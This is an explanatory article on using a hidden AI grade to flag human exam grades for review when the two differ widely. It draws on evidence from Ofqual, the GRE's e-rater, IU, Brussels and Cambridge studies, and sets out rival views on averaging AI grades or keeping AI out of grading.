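# Assisted corrective grading: AI that checks human grades and flags large differences

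## How grades are checked, and where an AI grade can enter

Assisted corrective grading is a way of checking the grades that people give to student work. A person grades the work as usual, and an AI system grades the same work without that person seeing the result. The AI grade is used only to flag the work for review by another person when the two grades are far apart.

Suppose a student writes a history essay worth 20 points. A human grader gives it 8. A language model, working from the same grading instructions, gives it 15, and the grader never sees that number. The discrepancy, the human grade minus the AI grade, is −7. The exam office has set a threshold of 4 points in either direction, so the essay goes to a human reviewer, who decides the final grade. The reviewer may discover that the essay continued on a loose sheet that the grader missed, and raise the grade to 14. Or the reviewer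 may find the essay long, fluent and mostly off topic, decide that the model gave credit for the fluency, and keep the 8.

Supporters say this design catches human mistakes without influencing human judgement. Others dispute whether seeing an AI grade would sway graders, whether large discrepancies indicate human mistakes, whether a hidden check leaves graders uninfluenced, and who is responsible for the final grade.

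British sources call the points on a piece of work a "mark" and use "grade" for the letter or number on the certificate. Below, "grade" means the points and "certificate grade" means the letter or number.

### Why anyone checks

Grades affect who gets into a course or a job, and students can't choose who grades them. In the summer of 2025, students in England produced more than 17 million exam scripts, and exam boards filled about 73,000 examiner contracts to grade them, according to Ofqual, the regulator of school exams in England. Keeping that many examiners consistent takes some organisation. Ofqual's rules require them to apply the criteria consistently "regardless of the identity of the Assessor, Learner or Centre", as Williamson points out in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper Ofqual published in January 2026.

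Complaints from schools seldom bring in work that was graded too generously, and they miss students whose schools never ask for a review. Schools in England can request one after results come out. *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) reports that schools challenged 4.6% of certificate grades that summer, and that reviews changed 1.1% of all grades awarded. Among challenged grades at GCSE (the exams students take at about 16), 24.1% went up and fewer than 0.1% went down. The grade that schools challenged most often was a 3, one below the 4 that many later courses require, so complaints bring in work that falls just below an important grade boundary.

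### How far qualified graders disagree

Human graders can disagree often even in mathematics, where one would expect them to agree. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an AI grading system for calculus quizzes at the University of California, Irvine, and compared human graders as a baseline. Two people independently graded the same 57 quizzes, each with the same three questions, for a total of 171 answers. Both used the same rubric, a written guide to what earns points. They gave exactly the same score on about 45% of the answers, and gaps of several score levels were common.

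That figure needs some care because the team had picked these questions as hard ones, and the sample rubric in the paper awards half-points, so two people can miss exact agreement by very little. The reviewers were also trained graduate students, undergraduates and advanced high-school students rather than experienced examiners. Still, experienced examiners do not do far better on exact agreement. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2018) collected international studies of six-point questions and found exact agreement between 46% and 75%. Agreement to within one point ran from 87% to 98%, so large differences were fairly rare even though small ones were routine.

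The same report gives Ofqual's figures by subject, based on about 16.4 million grading events from the summer of 2017. Nearly all of these compare an examiner's grade for an answer with a "definitive" grade set beforehand by senior examiners. Rhead and colleagues extended these comparisons from single answers to certificates by adding up the average difference and its variance for each question across the whole qualification, assuming that differences on separate questions are independent. The result is a bell curve of likely differences around a student's total. The chance of the definitive certificate grade is the share of that curve between the grade boundaries on either side. With a standard deviation of 3 points, no average bias and a grade band 10 points wide, a student in the middle of the band has about a 90% chance of the definitive grade, and a student right on a boundary about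 50%. Averaging this chance over the students who sat the exam gives one figure per qualification.

Those numbers ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for an English language and literature qualification. Ofqual's *11 things we know about marking and 2 things we don't …yet* (2019) gives averages of around 0.55 to 0.6 for history, English language and English literature. In every qualification, the chance of receiving the definitive grade or one next to it was above 0.95.

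These data are old, but no newer data by subject seem to be public. Ofqual measures consistency every year but has withheld the results because, according to *Opportunities for improving quality of marking*, publishing them might compromise the live monitoring of examiners. The worry makes sense, because a board could improve its published score by testing its examiners on easy answers. When a member of parliament asked about the quality of marking, Ofqual (2025) referred her to research it had already published.

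People disagree about what the figures mean. Sherwood weighted them by the number of students in each subject to get the figure in his title, *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?* An examiner replied under the article that boards choose their test answers partly because they provoke disagreement, which would make grading look worse than it is. Rhead and colleagues allow for that, and for the opposite bias if the test answers are too easy. The deeper disagreement is over the word "wrong". Sherwood objects that a student's grade depends on which examiner happened to mark the script, though he does not think examiners are careless. Ofqual responds that a second examiner's different grade may be just as legitimate as the first.

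### Slips, severity and judgement

Some disagreements come from slips, such as when a grader misses a page, adds up the total wrongly or leaves an answer ungraded. Graders who are shown a slip will normally agree that it is one. The regulator's *Guidance on considering marking errors on a review or appeal* has reviewers look for and correct slips before they consider anything that involves judgement.

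Severity and leniency show up only in a grader's average over a batch of essays. A severe grader might consistently give every essay two points fewer than colleagues would. This can't be detected from a single essay, since 11 is a believable grade for an essay that others would put at 13. The remedy is therefore to retrain the grader or adjust the whole batch.

Some differences between examiners' grades are differences of judgement, which more careful marking would not remove. Ofqual's example is an essay on the borderline between "clear knowledge" and "detailed knowledge", which one examiner grades 7 and another 8. Neither has made an error, and exam boards may not replace one legitimate grade with another on review. The legal test in the *GCE Guidance on considering Marking Errors on a review or appeal*, which covers A levels (the exams at about 18), is whether the grade "could not reasonably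 have been awarded" on the evidence. Administrative errors and an "unreasonable exercise of academic judgment" meet that test, but a merely different judgement does not. Reviewers seem able to apply this distinction. Ofqual's *Distinguishing between marking errors and differences of opinion* (2017) reported that examiners had told errors from differences of judgement when they reviewed the previous summer's grades.

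The size of a difference between two grades doesn't show whether it comes from a slip or a difference of judgement. A slip in addition can lower a grade by just one point. Yu and colleagues describe a calculus answer that got 2 points from a teaching assistant and 5 from an AI system, and they considered both scores defensible. The student had to find the local maximum values of x/(x² + 9), but made algebra errors in the derivative, found one of the two critical points, and never worked out the maximum. The teaching assistant used a scheme with only a few score levels, and the answer fell into a low one. The AI system used a finer rubric and gave partial credit under several headings.

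### The human checks that came first

The most direct check is double marking, in which two people grade the same work. The second grader does not see the first grade in blind double marking but does in visible double marking, where the first grade may influence the second. Some English exam boards blind-double-mark a random sample of longer answers. Under one arrangement, the student keeps the higher grade unless the two differ by more than an agreed tolerance. Under another, the second grader is always a senior examiner, whose grade stands. Double-marking every script would take more examiners and time than the system has, and Williamson notes that boards do not consider it feasible.

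When two grades are too far apart to reconcile, a testing programme can ask a third grader to decide. This is the closest human precedent for having AI flag large differences, because most work gets no further review and the extra grading goes to work whose two grades conflict.

In moderation by sampling, teachers grade their own students' coursework and the board regrades only a sample from each school. If the sample shows that a school is too strict or too generous, the board adjusts the school's grades. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) describes a similar routine for paper scripts, where examiners send samples of their grading to someone more senior.

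On-screen grading made it possible to test examiners with "seeds", which are real answers whose grades senior examiners have agreed beforehand. The software mixes these into an examiner's ordinary work, typically at a rate of about 5%, and the examiner cannot tell which they are. An examiner whose grades differ from the agreed ones by more than the tolerance may have to stop and retrain, and the board may recheck that person's earlier grading.

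Seeding is good at finding severe, lenient or erratic graders, but it cannot protect a particular student from a grading mistake, because the answers it tests already have their grades. If an examiner passes every seed and then overlooks a page of a student's essay, seeding will not detect the mistake. Outside the samples, most work in a large exam gets one reading by one person.

### How a language model produces a grade

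A language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue a text with likely words. To get a grade, a developer combines general instructions, the exam question, the rubric, the student's answer and usually a reference solution in one prompt. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats this until it has produced a comment and a number. Older scoring systems had to be trained on graded answers to each question, which made them awkward for exams with new questions every year. A language model does not need this training. However, even experts cannot trace how it arrived at the number, and the comment, however sensible, is not a reliable record of that process.

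The Irvine system ran mainly on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, which first transcribed the handwriting and then graded the transcription. Reviewers judged about 12% of the transcriptions problematic. In one early trial, the model transcribed a student's 3 + 2 = 6 as 3 + 2 = 5, which removed the mistake before grading. Telling the model not to correct errors made such cases rare. When Yu and colleagues had the model grade the 171 answers three times, it gave the same score each time on 77% of them. Across 3,945 answers from the course, its scores averaged 0.40 points below those of the teaching assistants, and between 68% and 86% fell within one point of theirs, depending on the quiz.

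Essays are harder for AI to grade. A Cambridge-led team had three leading AI systems, in versions current in April 2026, grade more than 750 psychology essays from three British universities. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), the systems chose the same degree band as human graders between 35% and 65% of the time. They tended to grade the best essays too low and the weakest too high, and they rewarded length and elaborate vocabulary.

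### Four points of entry

The history essay discussed earlier received an 8 from a human grader and a 15 from the AI. What happens to the student depends on the stage of grading at which the AI grade is used.

In suggestive grading, the first grader sees an AI grade and comments before grading the essay, and may accept, change or reject them. This can save labour and provide ready-made feedback, but the AI grade may pull the grader's own judgement towards it (anchoring), and the grader may scrutinise the AI's output too little (automation bias). Williamson adds that the labour saving disappears if a person properly reviews every answer.

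Contributory scoring combines the AI grade with the human grade to produce the result. A plain average gives the student 11.5, while other formulas weight the two grades unequally. A programme may still refer widely differing grades to another person, but the AI grade now affects results across the exam, including those of students whose grades nobody had reason to question.

The AI grade can serve purely as a check after the human has graded. The 8 stands unless a reviewer changes it, and an AI grade of 10 would not have triggered a review. In the testing industry's earlier check-score model, the machine score likewise decides only whether the work needs another human score. Assisted corrective grading, as a recent proposal named its version, takes this approach, and the Cambridge researchers suggest something similar. Williamson sees avoiding anchoring as an advantage, but says that reviewers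 must be confident in weighing the two grades and that boards would have to monitor whether some groups of students are flagged more often. The system can also flag a grader instead of an essay. A discrepancy of −7 on one script might come from a missed page, while an average of −3 over two hundred scripts looks more like a severe grader or a lenient model.

Last, the AI grade can replace the human one, and the student gets 15. Ofqual's rules forbid this for the qualifications it regulates. Elsewhere, some instructors have started letting AI grade. The law professor Jack Graves told the ABA Journal that he had used ChatGPT to grade student work and was "absolutely certain" that, used correctly, it scored essays more consistently than he did. In a survey cited by The Chronicle of Higher Education, 11% of American faculty used AI to grade to some extent. The AI can also grade most answers and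 leave the difficult ones to people, but students in the same exam then face slightly different standards. Specialists in automated scoring ask for much stronger evidence when a machine's score is used alone than when it only checks a person's score.

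## The case for a hidden AI check on human grades

Gobrecht, Tuma and colleagues (2024) named assisted corrective grading in *Beyond human subjectivity and error*. They work at IU International University of Applied Sciences, a private German university with more than 120,000 students, most of whom study wholly or partly online. The team had built an AI system to grade written exam answers of a few sentences each, and most of the paper is about how well the system grades. They suggest the hidden check as a way for a university to start using such a system while people still award the grades.

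### Checking the grader and checking the answer

Gobrecht and colleagues rank the possible uses of AI in grading from level 0, where people grade without AI, to level 4, where AI grades by itself, with AI doing more of the work at each level. Assisted corrective grading is near the bottom of this scale, and they propose two versions of it, use cases 1.1 and 2.1.

Use case 1.1 checks graders. Suppose someone grades 100 exams, each worth 100 points. The AI also grades them. For each exam, the software subtracts the AI grade from the human grade, then averages the 100 differences. A large average is a reason to look into how that person has been grading. The software reports only the average, so nobody sees the AI grade for an individual exam.

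Slips, misreadings by the AI and differences of judgement mostly cancel out when averaged over a large batch. If single discrepancies are independent and have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of 100 has a standard deviation of 1 point, so an average of −4 is unlikely to be chance. It could still mean that the AI is 4 points too generous. An exam office could investigate this by comparing the grader with colleagues who graded similar exams, since a generous AI would make all of them look strict.

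Exam boards already look for severe graders by using seeds, answers whose grades senior examiners have agreed on. The batch check needs no seeds and covers everything a person grades, but it replaces the senior examiners' agreed judgement with an AI's.

Checking the average of 100 exams doesn't help a student whose grader skipped a page, because one missed page barely changes the average. Use case 2.1 is meant to help that student. The software compares the human and AI grades question by question, and when they differ widely on an answer, it flags that answer for another person to review. The history essay example uses this version.

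Gobrecht and colleagues argue that the AI does not influence the graders, because it works in parallel with them, and that no student gets a grade from a machine, because people make every decision. Both claims are reasonable as far as they go. An AI grade can't sway a grader who has never seen it, but the AI may still influence a reviewer who sees its grade or a grader who knows that a check is running. And although people decide every grade, the AI's output determines which answers get a second look.

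They add that because every flag leads to a review, the university would learn how often reviews change the grade. If reviewers changed the grade after 60% of flags, the exam office would have a good reason to keep the check. If they changed it after 2%, the office might raise the threshold or drop the check. The university would learn this before the AI had any say in a student's result, which should appeal both to people who hope to move up the levels and to people who suspect that nobody should.

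*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) provides a small sample of such data. The study used Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to grade handwritten university exams. After the AI grading and the blind human grading of 35 exam papers were complete, the researcher compared the two sets of grades and re-examined questions on which they differed by half a point or more.

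The study lists 19 decisions from this exercise, and 11 of them changed a human grade. Eight human grades were raised to match the AI's, all on answers that deserved partial credit. Three more changed on a drawing that had the right shape in the wrong plane, where the researcher chose new grades independently of the AI's. The other eight human grades stood because the AI had rewarded keywords that showed no understanding, misread a crossed-out multiple-choice answer, misinterpreted a hand-drawn diagram or given too much credit.

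Eleven out of 19 is a high rate, but it comes from only a handful of papers, and the researcher could see both grades, so the changes don't prove that the original grades were wrong. The drawing is perhaps the most encouraging case for supporters of the design, because the second look was useful even though the AI's grade was apparently wrong too.

### A low bar for the machine

The argument for the check relies on people and machines making mistakes for different reasons. *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013), written for ETS, the American organisation that runs the GRE graduate admissions test, describes these differences. Human raters may avoid the highest and lowest scores, let one good feature influence their view of a whole essay, judge an essay against the ones they have just read, or become stricter or more lenient over time. A scoring program applies the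 same criteria to every essay. But the programs of that period could not judge arguments or check facts, and students could fool them.

Zhang's example is an experiment in which people tried to trick an early version of e-rater, ETS's scoring program. E-rater gave the highest score to a very long essay that repeated several paragraphs 37 times, while human raters gave it the lowest. On a scale from 1 to 6, averaging the two scores would have produced a 3.5 for an essay that deserved a 1. If e-rater had only been used to check the human score, the essay would have gone to another person because the scores differed so much, and that person would presumably have agreed with the first rater.

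This is why someone can think AI is unfit to award grades and still want it as a check. The Cambridge-led team that tested AI systems on psychology essays held roughly that view. An AI can be a worse grader than the person it checks and still be useful, as long as it catches enough of that person's mistakes to justify the extra reviews. When the AI wrongly flags a grade, a reviewer spends a few minutes confirming it, which is much less harmful than a wrong grade on a student's record.

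The design offers no protection when the person and the machine make the same mistake. If both grade a padded but fluent essay too high, their grades agree and nobody looks again. Zhang warns that programs trained on human scores can learn the raters' biases along with their standards, and they can't detect the biases they have learned. A check therefore needs a machine that grades sensibly without simply predicting the graders' scores. The IU experiment measured something closer to how well the machine predicts those scores.

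### The IU experiment

The IU system was an open-source language model that Gobrecht and colleagues had trained further on a large set of graded answers from the university's exams. To compare it with human graders, they took 1,600 answers from past exams in 16 courses. Four human experts and the model regraded these answers without knowing the official grades, and the team measured how far each new grade was from the official one.

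The model's median deviation from the official grades was 11%, compared with 20% for the re-graders, and the model came closer in 15 of the 16 courses. IU's *Revolutionising grading* (2024), the press release about the study, presents this as a sign that AI can reduce subjectivity and make grading fairer. The general-purpose models now used for grading are newer, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The team's method still matters because other studies of AI grading also use human grades as the standard for comparison.

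The experiment treats the official grade as correct, but a check is meant to question that grade. Suppose an answer deserves 6 points out of 10 and a generous official grader gives it 9. A re-grader correctly gives it 6, and the model, which has learned from other generous graders, gives it 8. The experiment would count the re-grader as off by 30% and the model as off by only 10%. If the model were running as a hidden check, it would compare its 8 with the official 9 and flag nothing. A model that reproduced every official grade would have no measured error in the experiment, but it would never flag a grade.

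A reasonable reply is that the training grades presumably came from many graders, whose individual errors would tend to average out, so the model may have learned what a typical IU grader would give. A check ought to catch grades that depart from that. This seems right for a single severe grader, or for someone who missed half an answer, but it doesn't help with habits that most of the university's graders share.

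The re-graders were also at a disadvantage because they had not graded those courses before, whereas the model had been trained on grades of the kind it had to predict. Some of their 20% may come from unfamiliarity with a course's expectations. Four people are also too few to represent human graders in general.

A figure from the paper's appendix makes the result look weaker still. The model's mean error was 18.3% when measured against the official grade, but 26.5% when measured against the average of the official grade and the re-grade. If all the graders made independent errors of about the same size, that average would be a better estimate of what an answer deserved than one person's grade, and the model should have been closer to it. Either the re-graders were much less accurate than the official graders, or the model had learned the official graders' habits, including their mistakes.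 Both explanations fit the set-up, and the experiment can't separate them. It is good evidence that a model could predict IU's grades better than newcomers to a course could, but it doesn't show whether the model's disagreements with those grades point to mistakes.

*Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) compared AI grades with official scores that were more reliable, because more than one examiner had already checked them and students had been able to review them. In one course, the AI grading led to the same course grade for 34 of 40 students, and the other six were one step away on a nine-step scale. Course grades can hide grading errors, since errors on different questions can cancel out. Still, this suggests that AI grades can come close to human grades that have been reviewed.

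The study recommends using AI as a second reader and an audit tool that flags large differences from the official scores. The AI's confidence ratings helped in deciding what to review first, but some of its high-confidence grades still differed from the examiners' scores. An exam office that sent only the AI's doubtful grades to a person would therefore miss discrepancies that a direct comparison would catch.

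IU does not seem to have put the check into use. In its 2024 press release, IU said that the system could already grade but that the legal and scientific conditions were not yet in place. It recommended that AI first support human graders, for example in preventing errors, and announced no start date. The contents list of IU's *Akademischer Jahresbericht 2025* (2025), its report on the academic year that ended in September 2025, includes two interviews about AI in teaching but nothing about a grading check. If IU has collected the data on flags and changed grades that its researchers described, it does not appear to have published them.

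The press release also overstates what the check does. In it, Thomas Zöller, a professor of data science and AI at IU, says the system gives examiners an "external benchmark for comparing their own assessment" and frees them from tedious work. But in a hidden check, the first grader can't see the AI's grade to compare it with their own. The check doesn't free anyone from grading either, because people still grade every answer and then review the flagged ones.

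### The check-score model in the GRE

When IU named the design, ETS had already been using a similar one for years. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) collects the research behind ETS's version. Each GRE test taker wrote two essays, one about a general issue and one analysing an argument, and two trained readers scored each essay from 1 to 6. This was expensive because the test produced so many essays, more than 1.3 million in 2012 alone by Zhang's count.

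ETS's e-rater program measured features such as grammar, organisation and vocabulary and combined them using weights learned from human scores. Critics objected that clever nonsense could fool such a program, and that it might misjudge people writing in a second language. In 2004 Brent Bridgeman of ETS suggested a compromise in which e-rater would run in the background and check a single human reader. If the two scores disagreed, a second reader would check whether, for example, the first reader had been tired or something in the essay had misled the program.

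ETS brought e-rater into GRE scoring in 2008. *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2012) describes the rule ETS adopted. If the human and machine scores differ by no more than 0.5 points, the human score stands. If they differ by more, a second person scores the essay and the two human scores are averaged. If the two human scores differ by more than a point, a third person scores it.

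If the first reader gives an essay about a general issue a 3 and the machine gives it a 3.4, the gap is 0.4 and the essay keeps its 3. If the machine gives it a 4.2 instead, the gap is 1.2 and a second reader scores the essay. If that reader gives it a 4, the essay's score is 3.5. If the second reader gives it a 5, the two human scores are two points apart and a third reader scores the essay. The GRE averaged the two closest scores after a third reading, so another 5 would make the essay's score 5.

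The machine's 4.2 appears in none of these sums, but it can still change the final score by prompting a second reading. Suppose the same test taker's other essay scored 4. Without a flag, the reported score is the average of 3 and 4, which is 3.5. If the machine flags the 3 and a second reader gives that essay a 4, the essay's score becomes 3.5. The average of 3.5 and 4 is 3.75, which the GRE rounded up to 4, half a point higher than without the flag.

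The rule also treats small and large mistakes differently. If the first reader was one point too harsh and the second is right, averaging removes only half the error. If the first reader was two points too harsh and two others agree with each other, the first score is discarded. In assisted corrective grading, a reviewer has to decide what the work deserves. The GRE version is easier to run, and perhaps easier on the readers, because nobody has to decide that the first reader made a mistake. But it would fit badly with England's rules for reviewing exam results, because averaging often replaces one legitimate grade with another.

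### What the check added

Bridgeman tested the idea on 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing test twice. He used each person's score from one occasion, based on at least four human ratings, as the benchmark, and measured how well different ways of scoring the essays from the other occasion predicted it. This avoids the circularity in the IU experiment because the benchmark came from different essays written on a different day, so an error in scoring one set could not carry over into the other.

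With one human reader per essay, 72.9% of people got a score within half a point of the yardstick. Adding the machine check raised this to 75.5%, while adding a second human reader instead raised it to 76.6%, so the check delivered about 70% of the benefit of a full second reading. The gain from the check was modest, at 2.6 percentage points, or about 155 of 5,950 people. People also write better on some days than on others, which limits how well any method can do on this test. Averaging the machine score into the result did slightly better than two human readers, at 77.7%, which is one argument for going further than a check.

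The check cost less than giving every essay a second human reader. But according to Wendler and Bridgeman, ETS still expected 41% of the issue essays and 47% of the argument essays to need more than one human score. For every 100 issue essays, that means at least 141 human readings instead of at least 200.

These figures make it harder to use the GRE as a precedent for flagging large differences. Its threshold was small, half a point on a six-point scale. The history essay example used 4 points out of 20, a fifth of the scale, which would flag far less work. ETS chose its tight threshold partly because the machine scored some groups of test takers differently from human readers. Much of the benefit in Bridgeman's test may have come from second readings that smoothed out small differences, so a university that reviews only the most extreme 3% of its exams can't count on the same improvement.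 Such a review might well catch skipped pages and wrongly added totals, but the GRE results don't separate those errors from ordinary differences of judgement.

The costs also differ. ETS already paid two people to read every essay, so the check let it drop many of the second readings. Most universities and exam boards have only one person grade most submissions, so a hidden check would give them extra work. It would provide some of the protection of double marking at a lower price, and whether that is worth it depends on how many mistakes the reviews correct.

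### A deliberately biased machine

If the machine only triggers extra human readings, a bad machine should waste money without spoiling grades. At ETS, Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014) tested whether such a check could replace all-human scoring in the revised GRE. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, they first confirmed that the human scores were consistent enough to build on. They then compared eight versions of the scoring model for each type of essay and tried the models on people who took the test in spring 2012.

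In the last phase, the researchers deliberately biased the model to simulate what would happen if ETS had trained it on a less able group of test takers. This is a realistic worry because test takers change over time, and a model built on one year's essays may not suit the next year's. With the biased model, the need for further human scoring rose by 5% to 8%, but the final writing scores moved closer to those that all-human scoring would have produced.

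Under the GRE's rules, a biased machine disagrees with the first reader more often, so more essays go to a second reader and more final scores are averages of two human scores. A machine so bad that it disagreed with everyone would send every essay to a second reader, returning the GRE to its old system at its old cost. If the machine's score were averaged into the result instead, its bias would go straight into the students' scores.

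This is probably the best evidence that supporters of a hidden check have, although it depends on the GRE's arrangements. The benchmark was all-human scoring, which favors any change that adds human readings. ETS also had a large pool of trained readers who could take on the extra work. An exam office with three reviewers and a week until results day might respond to a surge of flags by raising the threshold or rushing the reviews. A biased machine could then do real damage by filling the queue with sound grades and delaying the review of mistaken ones.

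## Two rival views: give the AI grade more weight, or keep it out

Suppose the AI had given the history essay 11 points instead of 15. The human grade is 8, so the gap of 3 is below the threshold of 4 and the essay gets no review. The university then makes no further use of the AI grade, even though it might be more accurate than the human grade.

Some critics of the hidden check think it is wasteful and would let the AI grade count towards the result or save the graders some work. Others think the university should never have put the essay through an AI.

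### Averaging the two grades

In *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, ETS's own researchers Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) argued that ETS should replace the GRE's check with a combined score. They compared six ways of calculating scores on six samples of essays, and recommended combining human and machine scores for each essay and for the writing section as a whole. Bridgeman's earlier test also supported this, since averaging in the machine score predicted people's results on another day slightly better than the check did.

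It may seem odd that adding a machine's flawed score to a person's could make the result more accurate. Take four invented essays that all deserve a 4:

| Essay | Human score | Machine score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The human and the machine are each wrong by one point every time. Their average is right on B and C and still one point off on A and D, so the average error falls from 1 point to half a point. The gaps on B and C exceed half a point, so under the GRE's check ETS would have paid a second reader to score them, whereas averaging corrects both at no extra cost.

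This works because the human and the machine make unrelated mistakes. If their errors are independent, with standard deviations h and m, and the human score has weight w, the combined error has a standard deviation of √(w²h² + (1 − w)²m²). Suppose a person grading the history essays has a standard deviation of 2 points and the AI has one of 4. A plain average has a standard deviation of about 2.2, worse than the person alone. But if the person's grade gets 80% of the weight and the AI's gets 20%, it drops to about 1.8. Even a poor grader can improve the result if its grade gets a small enough weight. Zhang mentions programmes that give the machine between a third and two thirds of the weight but still call in another person when the two scores are far apart.

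Averaging can't remove a mistake that the AI makes consistently. The Cambridge-led team that tested AI on psychology essays found that it graded the best ones too low. If a person rightly gives an outstanding history essay 19 and the AI gives it 16, a plain average lowers the grade by 1.5 points. A hidden check with a threshold of 4 keeps the grade at 19 because the two grades differ by only 3 points.

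Essays written with AI pose a similar problem. *AI-generated Essays* (2024) reports that e-rater tended to score such essays higher than human raters did, because their language was almost flawless but their content was shallow. If a person gives one of these essays a 3 and e-rater gives it a 4, averaging the two scores adds half a point for polished language. Under the GRE's check, another person would read the essay.

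The GRE evidence also comes from an older kind of scoring software than a language model. In *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025), also from ETS, argue that generative AI needs more extensive evidence before a testing programme relies on its scores, because its workings are harder to inspect and its scores may be less consistent. A university therefore could not rely on ETS's 2017 results alone to justify averaging a chatbot's grade with a human's.

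ETS's public documents don't make clear whether it adopted the combined score. Its *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025) says that e-rater scores each essay, but not what ETS does with that score. The test-preparation site PrepScholar, in *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?*, and the admissions consultancy Inspira Advantage (2026) both say that ETS averages the human and machine scores when they closely agree. Otherwise, they say, a second person scores the essay and ETS averages the two human scores. If they are right, the GRE has moved from using the machine score as a check to contributory scoring.

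Since September 2023 the GRE has had one essay instead of two, so a second essay's score no longer reduces the effect of a reader's mistake. ETS's *Reliability and Standard Error of Measurement* gives the writing score a standard error of 0.40. By ETS's rule of thumb, about one test taker in 20 has a score more than 0.8 points away from their "true" score, on a scale that runs to 6. This is a good reason to get more information about each essay, from either a machine or another reader.

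### Letting the AI grade first

Averaging saves no work at a university with one grader per essay, since that person still has to grade everything. To reduce the grader's work, the AI has to grade the essays first.

Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*, tried this in two undergraduate courses at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. The students took six ten-minute tests, each with two handwritten exercises. The tests were low-stakes, adding at most one point in total to an exam grade out of 20.

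Software scanned the tests, cut out each answer and removed anything that identified the student. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 graded each answer five times, using the question, a worked solution and a key that divided the points among small steps. The highest score became the provisional grade, because the team preferred to err in the student's favour. A human grader then saw the answer, the five scores and the model's reasons, and accepted or overruled the provisional grade.

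The keys needed the most refinement. One early key gave 4 points out of 10 for "factoring correctly", and the model awarded them for any factorisation, even one that didn't help solve the problem. The team also hoped that disagreement among the five scores would reveal the model's mistakes. They found no cut-off that reliably separated mistakes from harmless variation, so a person had to check every answer.

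Six experienced graders then graded sets of 30 answers with and without the AI's help, in varying order. The help cut grading time by an average of 23.3% (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 40.5%), though the paper's introduction gives a lower saving of about 16%. Neither figure seems to include the time spent writing and testing the keys, which would matter less in a course with hundreds of students.

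The team measured agreement with weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more than small ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. When two people graded without AI, their agreement ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 across six questions. When they graded with AI, their agreement with the model ranged from 0.50 to 0.91. On three of the questions, both graders agreed with the model more closely than they had agreed with each other. The 0.50 was for a question on which the graders had applied a step that wasn't in the key.

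These results don't show that the AI made the grades more accurate. The graders saw the model's grade before choosing their own, so close agreement could mean that the model was right or that they followed it. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues see signs of anchoring, though they describe it as a stabilising influence. In about 3% of cases, the gap between the grader and the model was larger than any gap between two human graders, so the graders were not simply accepting every AI grade.

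Jim Dickinson takes a harsher view of such arrangements in *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), published by the British higher-education news site Wonkhe. He argues that letting AI grade first saves time only if the academic doesn't redo the thinking, and that the grade then stops being the academic's own judgement. His argument seems too strong for a short calculus exercise, where a grader can check whether a student cancelled a common factor faster than the grader can work out a fair number of points from scratch. It is more convincing for essays, because nobody can properly check a grade of 15 without reading the essay, and reading takes much of the grading time.

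The hidden check doesn't save labour, which is a weakness for a department that can't get its grading done, though a supporter can reply that it was never meant to save labour. If grading takes ten hours, the Brussels method might save two, while a hidden check would add the time for reviews.

### When the AI ranks and teachers set the scale

No More Marking, a British company, sells a system that saves far more work. Its guide *Double Marker* describes the product for practice exams in GCSE English. The AI uses comparative judgement, in which a judge compares pieces of work with one another instead of awarding points. Many such comparisons produce a ranking and a scale.

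Teachers grade a sample of the work, equivalent to six or seven scripts each, using the exam board's criteria and without seeing the AI's results. The software then fits the AI's scale to the teachers' grades. If teachers give an average of 16 points out of 40 to scripts at 50 on the AI's scale, and 24 to scripts at 70, a script at 60 would get about 20, even if no teacher had graded it. The company also compares a fifth of each school's scripts with those from other schools, so that a 20 reflects the same standard everywhere.

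Here the AI decides which essays are better, and the teachers decide how many points that quality is worth. The system flags a script if a teacher's grade is very different from the AI's, and a senior marker can override the AI-derived grade. This is almost the reverse of the hidden check, because people now check the AI. But this kind of flag can't protect a student whose script no teacher has graded, because there is no human grade to compare with the AI's.

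No More Marking tried the system with 14 schools in June and July 2026 and then filled 50 places for an autumn round. Schools evidently want to spend less time marking. The company calls the AI's ranking "incredibly reliable", but it has an obvious interest in saying so, and the number of schools taking part isn't evidence of accuracy. The system may still be worth using for practice exams, because a wrong grade does limited harm and teachers can spend the time they save on teaching.

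The Brussels tests and Double Marker are low-stakes uses, so they offer little guidance on whether to give AI this much influence over a final exam. The main high-stakes example is the GRE, where the machine's score was at most one part of the result.

### Why some people want AI kept out

Many people who want AI kept out of grading care more about who reads the work than about how accurately it is graded. The Cambridge-led OpRaise project held nine focus groups with 14 staff and 11 students. Its *AI in University Assessment* reports that participants described a "social contract" between students and academics, with shared expectations of respect, fairness and mutual support. Students do the work, and someone who knows the subject takes the trouble to read it. Some students said they would feel "cheated" if AI graded their work. One worried that a student who had worked hard might feel the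 essay "hasn't been received by anyone of importance".

The report also says that academics learn from grading how students think, which helps them teach and design courses. One student asked, "If both the students and the teachers are using it, then like, who's learning?" An academic who stopped grading might lose the skill of judging work, and new staff might never develop it. OPRAISE warns that a university might find it hard to return to human grading once it had moved its staff and money elsewhere.

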